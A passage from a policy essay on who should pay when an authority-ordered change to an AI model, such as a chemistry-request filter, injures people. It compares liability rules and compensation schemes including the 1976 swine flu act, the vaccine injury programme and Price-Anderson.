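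The idea that whoever profits from a risk should pay for it is much older. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine burned a farmer's hay, and an English judge said that an owner who profits from such a machine ought to pay compensation. A developer also profits from its model. But the filter mainly benefits the public, which suffers fewer chemical injuries, so the same principle gives taxpayers a reason to contribute. French law sometimes requires the state to pay for this kind of reason. In *La Fleurette* (1938), France's highest administrative court made the state compensate a dairy company for a lawful ban on its cream substitute, because the company had borne a special burden for everyone's benefit.

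### Should the developer pay whatever it was told?

Strict liability would avoid much of the argument about fault. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would impose strict liability on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers only disasters, such as 100 deaths or property damage of more than $1 billion, so it would not apply to the $10 million example. All the developers in the chain that produced the model would be jointly and severally liable, and could claim contribution from one another according to how much of the harm each had caused.

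The bill lists no defence for obeying an order. An authority that specified a filter would normally not be one of the developers the bill covers, so the bill would not make it contribute. If its filter caused 100 deaths, those developers would bear the authority's share as well. The bill would also void contracts that require anyone else to reimburse them. As worded, this might include a government's written promise to cover the cost of its own instructions, although a state probably couldn't cancel a promise the federal government had lawfully made.

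A New Jersey bill introduced in October 2026 would apply to much smaller losses. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that providers would have to ensure their chatbots don't injure users, and could be liable even after taking all reasonable care. A developer that had tested the filter and warned the authority might still have to pay. Since the duty is to users, it is uncertain whether it would cover a child whose parent had asked the question.

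Members of Congress are considering several other ways to assign liability. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Other senators have discussed an approach closer to negligence, in which the commerce secretary could enforce a duty of care by demanding proof of reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

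Supporters of strict liability argue that it merely makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The Institute for Law & AI, defending a Californian bill, argued that building a model should still be profitable if it creates more value than harm. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. These arguments also have some force for changes ordered by an authority. A developer that expects to pay in any case has a strong reason to test the filter and press the authority to correct it.

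Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a user asks about safe doses of a common medicine, a good answer may prevent an injury, but the developer earns little or nothing from it. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody misuses such an answer, it will make the model refuse too often. Ramakrishnan quotes Shavell's reply, which is to combine strict liability with subsidies for beneficial activities, but doubts that any government could target a subsidy precisely enough to reward particular kinds of answer. This is less difficult when an authority has ordered the change, because it has already identified the behaviour it wants and could pay for the side effects.

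He also describes a university that takes a copy of a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. If the retrained model misdiagnoses a patient, he finds it hard to believe that a court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. The same reasoning should apply to a developer whose model an authority has retrained. The reasoning is weaker in the filter case, because the developer installed the filter and knew about the fault.

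Strict liability can also fail when a disaster would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster costing $200 billion. It can choose between three safety programmes. Whatever happens, it can lose no more than its $5 billion:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
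| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m |

A strictly liable developer that only wants to save money chooses the basic programme. For society, the comprehensive programme is easily worth its price, because it lowers the expected harm from the basic programme's $2 billion to $200 million. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a reason to do more, because a careful company can escape liability altogether.

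On Ramakrishnan's own figures, this works only partly. If a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, adopting it costs the developer $50 million and removes the liability, so the developer prefers it to the basic one at $60 million. But if the court demands the comprehensive programme, the developer saves money by staying with the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Neither rule is enough for very large disasters, and Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed. A large developer could pay for a $10 million loss, but the auditor might not be able to.

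Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the opposite complaint, that negligence does not cover failures that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. Both positions are harder to apply when an overseer orders a developer to install a change, because the developer has not freely chosen to take the risk. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises further doubts, including that strict liability could discourage open models or push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

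### What each rule encourages

Under the rules that protect compliance, a developer wants the most detailed order it can get. In the example, a complete defence could save it up to $9 million. It may therefore offer to draft the order for the authority to adopt, even if its engineers know a better method that nobody has yet approved.

Some proposals would protect developers from liability on much weaker grounds than an order. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure as a "carrot". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for harms such as 100 deaths if they had published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar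 safety protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The agency would not have to find the models safe. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

A detailed order also gives a developer a reason to follow it literally. Adding a poison control centre's telephone number to the filter's refusal message would help the child. But if the order specified the message, the family's lawyers might argue that any addition departed from the order, so a cautious legal department might advise leaving the number out.

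Authorities want to avoid blame, so they have the opposite incentive. They can write vague orders and give the details in meetings. The developer then loses its defence without gaining much freedom, because it knows from the meetings what the authority will accept.

Whether a developer makes a system too cautious depends on which injuries the law compensates. The filter discussed earlier cut injuries from bad advice from 100 to 20 but caused ten by blocking first aid. If the law compensates only injuries from bad advice, a developer will keep tightening the filter to prevent the last 20, however many people the filter refuses to help. If the law compensates both kinds equally, the developer has to weigh them against each other. An order that measures only dangerous answers can lead to the same over-caution.

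Another reason auditors may become too cautious is that their share of the loss depends on the rule and on who else is liable. With 10% of the fault, the auditor in the example could bear anything from $1 million to $10 million. It might refuse to examine ordered changes, or charge so much that a developer hires someone less careful.

### A middle rule

A better rule would divide responsibility according to how precisely the authority had specified the harmful feature and who knew of the danger. No legislature or court has adopted this proposal. The closest published basis for it is Hilbert's work, which grades each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and what it could foresee. Hilbert compares a model to a die with a vast number of sides. The company that makes the die doesn't choose the result of any particular throw, but it is responsible for how it weighted the sides.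 On this analogy, an authority that dictates a filter shares that responsibility because it has changed how some of the sides are weighted.

The proposal would work roughly as follows:

| Authority's involvement | Developer knew and said nothing | Developer warned and the authority insisted | Neither knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result order | Developer | Mostly developer, if a safer method was available | Developer |
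| Specified change | Mostly developer | Mostly authority | Shared |
| Direct edit | Shared | Authority | Mostly authority |

In the example, the developer knew about the fault and kept quiet, so 50% is arguably too low. If it had sent its test results to the authority and the authority had refused to alter the filter, a division of 10% for the developer, 80% for the authority and 10% for the auditor would be more reasonable.

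The middle rule differs from the government contractor defence, which includes a duty to warn but protects the supplier either completely or not at all. Under the middle rule, a partly specified change would reduce the developer's share of the loss without removing it. A court would also consider what the authority actually dictated, including in meetings, so that neither side could control the outcome just by choosing the wording of the order.

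### What an order would have to contain

The rule would work only if the order produced the evidence a court needs. Both sides should agree on tests to run before and after the change. These should cover the dangerous requests and nearby subjects such as first aid and medicines. The order should specify how much deterioration would require the developer to stop and report back. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation and other industries, that thorough documentation can reduce a responsible developer's liability, so developers may benefit from these records too.

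The developer should keep everything needed to rerun the old version. Storage is cheap, since a model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting that copy from theft is harder, so the order should specify who holds it and for how long, ideally until the time limit for injury claims has passed.

The developer also needs a written right to object, using its test results as evidence, and the authority should have to reply with reasons by a fixed date. An objection should not count as an admission of fault, or developers will hesitate to make one. An expiry date, perhaps after six months or at the release of the next model, would force both sides to check whether an old filter still suits a new system.

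Finally, the order should allow equivalent alternatives, as American aviation rules do. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that may require an inspection, a repair or a new part. Anyone may propose a different method or deadline, and the FAA can approve it if it provides an acceptable level of safety. The operator has to follow the directive until the FAA approves an alternative. An AI developer could likewise propose a filter that blocks the same dangerous requests but lets first-aid questions through.

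This procedure would also clarify who is responsible. A developer that knew of a safer filter and never proposed it could hardly claim that it had no choice. If the developer proposed one and the authority refused, most of the responsibility would pass to the authority. The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because engineers can often measure whether two repairs are equally strong, while two filters that block the same test questions may still affect other subjects differently.

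Aviation also shows why a detailed order should not protect a company that knows more than the authority. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual. The directive did not mention MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crash. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and Boeing later accepted liability for compensatory damages. Boeing had designed the software and understood it far better than the airlines did.

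### Objections to the middle rule

Developers might send authorities a great many warnings so that they could always produce one after an accident. A court should therefore give weight only to a specific warning that includes the developer's evidence.

The emphasis on knowledge could also reward ignorance, a problem that Ramakrishnan sees in liability generally. To counter this, the rule would have to treat a developer as knowing whatever the agreed tests would have revealed, and it should treat an authority that skipped its own checks the same way. A court would still have to divide responsibility for dangers that nobody thought to test for, with little evidence to go on.

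Some orders can't wait for all these steps. If criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, an authority may need to restrict it within the hour. An emergency order could take effect without prior tests but expire after, say, 14 days unless the authority completed them. The developer would need protection from liability for obeying the order in the meantime, unless it had concealed a known danger.

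Another fair objection is that the victim should not have to wait while two organisations argue over their shares of the loss. The European approach of paying the victim first and dividing the loss afterwards answers this well, provided the party that pays can recover the others' shares. The AI LEAD Act offers a more limited safeguard. According to a summary in the National Law Review, a company that modified an AI product could ask to be dismissed from the case only if the developer was available to be sued and able to pay.

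The authority's immunity is the hardest problem for the middle rule. Suppose the developer's warning reduces its share from 50% to 10% and raises the authority's to 80%. Under joint and several liability, if the family collects from the developer, the developer still bears $9 million, as much as if it had given no warning. If each party pays only its own share, the warning helps the developer, but the family's compensation falls from $6 million to $2 million. Unless the warning clears the developer completely, it either doesn't help the developer or helps it at the victim's expense, so the rule can work properly only if someone pays the authority's share.

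## Who compensates the victim if the overseer cannot be sued?

Nobody covers the overseer's share unless a legislature has created a fund, an insurer has agreed to pay, or a government has promised to pay in a contract. No country appears to have a fund for people harmed by an ordered change to an AI model. The United States has tried several arrangements for vaccines, nuclear reactors, anti-terrorism products and weapons. Some protect a company from lawsuits and give victims another source of money in exchange, while others only protect the company.

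### Swine flu, where the government took the makers' place

In January 1976 swine flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one person. President Gerald Ford wanted to vaccinate the whole population, but courts had begun to hold vaccine makers liable for mistakes in public programmes run by others. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a girl developed polio after a Texas county clinic gave her Wyeth's vaccine. Wyeth had put a warning in the package, but it still had to pay because nobody had passed the warning on to her parents. The makers of the swine flu vaccine feared similar claims, and insurers refused to cover them, according to a White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. A developer that has to install somebody else's filter could likewise object to being held liable for other people's mistakes.

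Congress responded in August with the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976*, which made the United States the only defendant for injuries from the vaccine. Victims could rely on strict liability where state law allowed it, and the discretionary function exception did not apply to claims about what the makers or clinics had done. The makers could not profit from the vaccine. If a maker had been negligent or had broken its contract, the government could recover the resulting damages from it.

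More than 45 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. About one in 100,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In 1978 the government agreed to compensate these people without proof of negligence, and accepted that the vaccine was the cause if symptoms had begun within ten weeks of vaccination. It based that period on a federal study of when the extra cases occurred. One court put the overall risk for vaccinated people at about four times the normal rate, which means there was about a 75% chance that the vaccine had caused any given case among them.

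By December 1983 the government had paid more than $73 million, or less than $2 per person vaccinated, according to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985). Claims outside the ten weeks were much less predictable. In *Hockett v. United States* (1984), a woman whose doctors diagnosed the syndrome six months after her vaccination won about $324,000. Her expert relied on a theory that several other courts had rejected, and the government's lawyer had failed to object in time.

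### A tax on every dose

Lawsuits against vaccine makers rose from three in 1981 to 255 in 1986, according to a presentation at the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026). Some makers stopped producing vaccines and others raised their prices. In 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which protects the makers of routine vaccines and the people who administer them. A tax on each dose pays for it.

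Claimants have to use the programme before they can sue, but they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. An official table lists injuries and the period in which the first symptoms must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the claimant must prove that the vaccine probably caused it. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress has never raised either limit. Claimants can reject the outcome and go to court, although the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they can't sue over a vaccine's design.

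By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions, and about half of those decided had succeeded. Claimants had received about $5 billion and their lawyers about $650 million, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that helps run the programme. HRSA reports that a case takes two to three years on average. About 60% of the compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme therefore pays some people whose injuries had another cause, which is one drawback of avoiding a trial over each injury.

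### Emergency medicines and a much smaller fund

The PREP Act of 2005 gives companies stronger protection and victims much less. It applies to vaccines, drugs and devices, including Covid-19 vaccines, that the health secretary lists during a public health emergency. Makers, distributors and health workers are immune from nearly all claims, except those for wilful misconduct.

People with serious injuries can apply to a separate compensation programme, which Congress funds through the annual budget. They must usually file within a year of receiving the product. Unless a table covers their case, they must also produce "compelling" evidence that the product directly caused the injury. The programme pays medical expenses, some lost income and a death benefit, but nothing for pain and suffering. HRSA staff decide the claims, and no court can review their decisions, as the Congressional Research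 Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) explains.

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 1, 2026, the programme had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90. It had rejected 2,673 for missing the deadline, and another 6,756 claims were still pending. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) reports a little over $13 million in payments, nearly three-quarters of them below $10,000. Peter Meyers, a law professor, called the programme a "black hole" in Medical Xpress (2020).

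Some of the rejected claims were surely weak, so the low success rate alone doesn't prove that the programme is unfair. But a one-year deadline would work particularly badly for AI. The parents in the chemistry filter example might not learn until years later, perhaps from someone else's lawsuit, that an authority had ordered the filter.

### Reactor owners who insure one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers much larger losses. The owner of a nuclear power plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to $158 million per reactor:

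$500 million + (95 × $158 million) = about $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge on the contributions can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more. After a severe release of radiation, the owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims mainly have to prove that the accident caused their losses.

The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and cost about $71 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). No accident has yet required the shared layer. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay for insurance against the worst disasters. The 2011 Fukushima accident supports their criticism. It involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the American limit for a similar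 accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might bankrupt the plant's owner before every victim was paid.

A separate part of the Act covers companies that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy. The government reimburses these contractors for up to $16.6 billion per accident. The Department of Energy (2023) argues that this supports safe practices and is cost-effective, though it is defending its own programme. The department can also fine contractors for safety violations, and individuals who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties, which is a better answer to fears that contractors will be careless.

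### Protection without a fund

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism products, from scanners to security services. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. If terrorists attack and the product fails, the seller owes no more than the amount of that insurance. Victims can't claim punitive damages, and each defendant owes only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

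If the department also certifies the product, a court presumes that the government contractor defence applies, even if the buyer was a private company. A victim can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it submitted information to the department. Cohen (2002) noted in *Homeland Security Act of 2002* that the wording might protect a seller whose product had a manufacturing fault, although the ordinary defence would not.

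No fund pays a victim who loses because of this presumption. Courts have hardly tested the Act. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel owner MGM argued that the Act protected it because it had hired an approved security firm. MGM settled the victims' claims for up to $800 million before any court ruled on that argument.

The same 2002 law shielded the makers of smallpox vaccine from lawsuits. Victims could sue the government instead, but unlike in 1976, they had to prove negligence, and the discretionary function exception still applied. Few health workers volunteered for the vaccine, partly because they feared going uncompensated if it injured them. Congress added a compensation fund in 2003.

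### Promises in defence contracts

A defence supplier can also ask for an indemnity. Under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, the Pentagon and some other agencies can promise to reimburse a contractor for losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" that its insurance does not cover. The contract defines the risk, and reimbursement has no fixed ceiling. The promise normally excludes losses caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers. The Agent Orange manufacturers in *Hercules* had no written promise of this kind. The government does not appear to publish the total it has paid under these indemnities.

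Contractors may now ask for these promises more often, because *Hencely* narrowed their protection. A lawyer for contractors told Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) that companies without immunity, insurance or an indemnity would have to add the risk to their prices. A developer supplying a military-tuned model could ask for such a promise or raise its price.

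However, an indemnity doesn't give the victim a new claim. If the government contractor defence succeeds, the contractor owes no damages for the indemnity to reimburse, and the victim gets nothing.

### How insurers treat AI

Ordinary liability insurance has the same limitation, and it is becoming less dependable for AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

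Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. They can price the risk of a single chatbot failing, but if thousands of businesses use the same model, one bad update could injure customers at all of them. An authority's order could make this worse by putting the same faulty filter into every company's model.

Other firms do insure AI systems. Munich Re has insured their performance since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with its own safety standard and audits. Its founders argued in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers would make developers safer because insurers lose money when a model fails. The founders would profit from that arrangement, but their reasoning is sound if insurers can measure the risk. Insurers will have little claims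 history for a change that an overseer has only just ordered.

### Proposals for AI

Eastland reports that the Trump administration's AI task force told developers in October 2026 to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. The task force did not create a compensation fund. The administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, which can't help a victim when it holds nobody liable.

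Most of the recent American bills on AI liability shields, including California's SB 813 and the Illinois bill, resemble the SAFETY Act more than the vaccine programme. Dean Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies certify developers, who would then be protected from claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, provided the developers publish documentation. A patient could still sue the doctor, but that would help little if the doctor behaved reasonably and the error came from a filter that an overseer had ordered.

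Supporters argue that certification rewards developers for meeting a higher standard than the law requires. That is a fair argument for reducing penalties, but a weaker one for leaving an injured person uncompensated, since a certified model can still fail.

Compulsory insurance would make more money available for victims. Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance for dangerous models. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would cover catastrophic losses and charge each developer according to its risk. The charge would be hard to set because nobody has reliable figures for how likely an AI catastrophe is.

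A compulsory insurance policy would help victims after an ordered change only if it paid even when the developer had a defence. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 offers a model. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets member states use or create schemes for victims who can't obtain compensation because nobody is liable under the directive or the liable company is insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money. They could cover someone whose claim failed because a legal requirement caused the defect. But the directive doesn't require member states to have such a scheme, so the provision doesn't help victims in countries without one.

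### Which scheme would suit an ordered change?

| Model | Speed of payment | Pressure on the developer | Cost to the public | Very large losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swine flu Act | Fairly quick if the government accepts causation, slow otherwise | Government can recover from a careless developer | Open-ended | Treasury pays |
| Vaccine programme | Two to three years | Weak, since careful and careless makers pay the same tax | Low if the tax is high enough | Fund could run out |
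| PREP Act | Slow, with a long backlog | Very weak | Low, because few claims succeed | Congress must provide money |
| Price-Anderson | Insurance first, then contributions over several years | Moderate, through insurers and other owners | None below the cap | About $16.3 billion, then Congress decides |
| SAFETY Act | No payment if the defence succeeds | Depends on the approval process | Low for taxpayers, high for victims | Limited to the seller's insurance |
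| Defence indemnity | As slow as the lawsuit | Depends on the contract | Open-ended | Depends on the contract |

The swine flu Act is the best starting point for a specified change, because the government that chose the change would pay the victim and then recover money from anyone who had been careless. In the $10 million example, the Treasury would pay the family in full. It would then recover $5 million from the developer and, if the statute covered auditors, $1 million from the auditor. The Treasury would bear the remaining $4 million, the immune authority's share.

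An AI statute modelled on the 1976 Act would have to bar the government from using the developer's defence of having obeyed the order. The 1976 Act transferred the makers' liability to the government, so a copy might also transfer that defence. Price-Anderson similarly makes reactor owners give up defences after a severe accident. The AI statute should also state that the discretionary function exception doesn't protect the order itself.

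The ten-week rule could be useful too. Experts could compare the old and new versions of a model once for each common type of failure, and the government could accept that the change caused a victim's harm if the new version failed in that way more than twice as often. Later victims would then not need their own experts. This would work for a filter that blocks first-aid advice, but probably not for a change that made the model worse at an unrelated subject nobody had tested.

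For a result order, the developer should normally remain liable, backed by insurance. Very large losses would require something closer to Price-Anderson's industry pool, but AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had to raise $15 billion in equal shares, each would owe $2.5 billion. A shared filter could also expose all six to claims at the same time, whereas an accident at one reactor leaves the other owners able to pay. The government would therefore have to cover whatever the pool could not pay.

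The strongest objection to a government-funded scheme is that it could make both the authority and the developer careless. A right to recover the money from the developer answers part of this objection, but an authority may be reluctant to use it, because the developer would defend itself by criticising the authority's order. An independent body could decide whether to recover the money instead. Charging some of the cost to the authority's own budget would give it a reason to test its orders, though too large a charge might stop it from issuing useful ones.

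Politics could also distort a list of compensable AI injuries. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has argued for adding autism to the vaccine programme's list, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it, and KFF reports concern that such additions could bankrupt the fund. The vaccine programme requires expert review and a 180-day public comment period before its list changes. An AI scheme would need similar safeguards, but a list that takes years to amend would soon be out of date for models that developers replace every few months.
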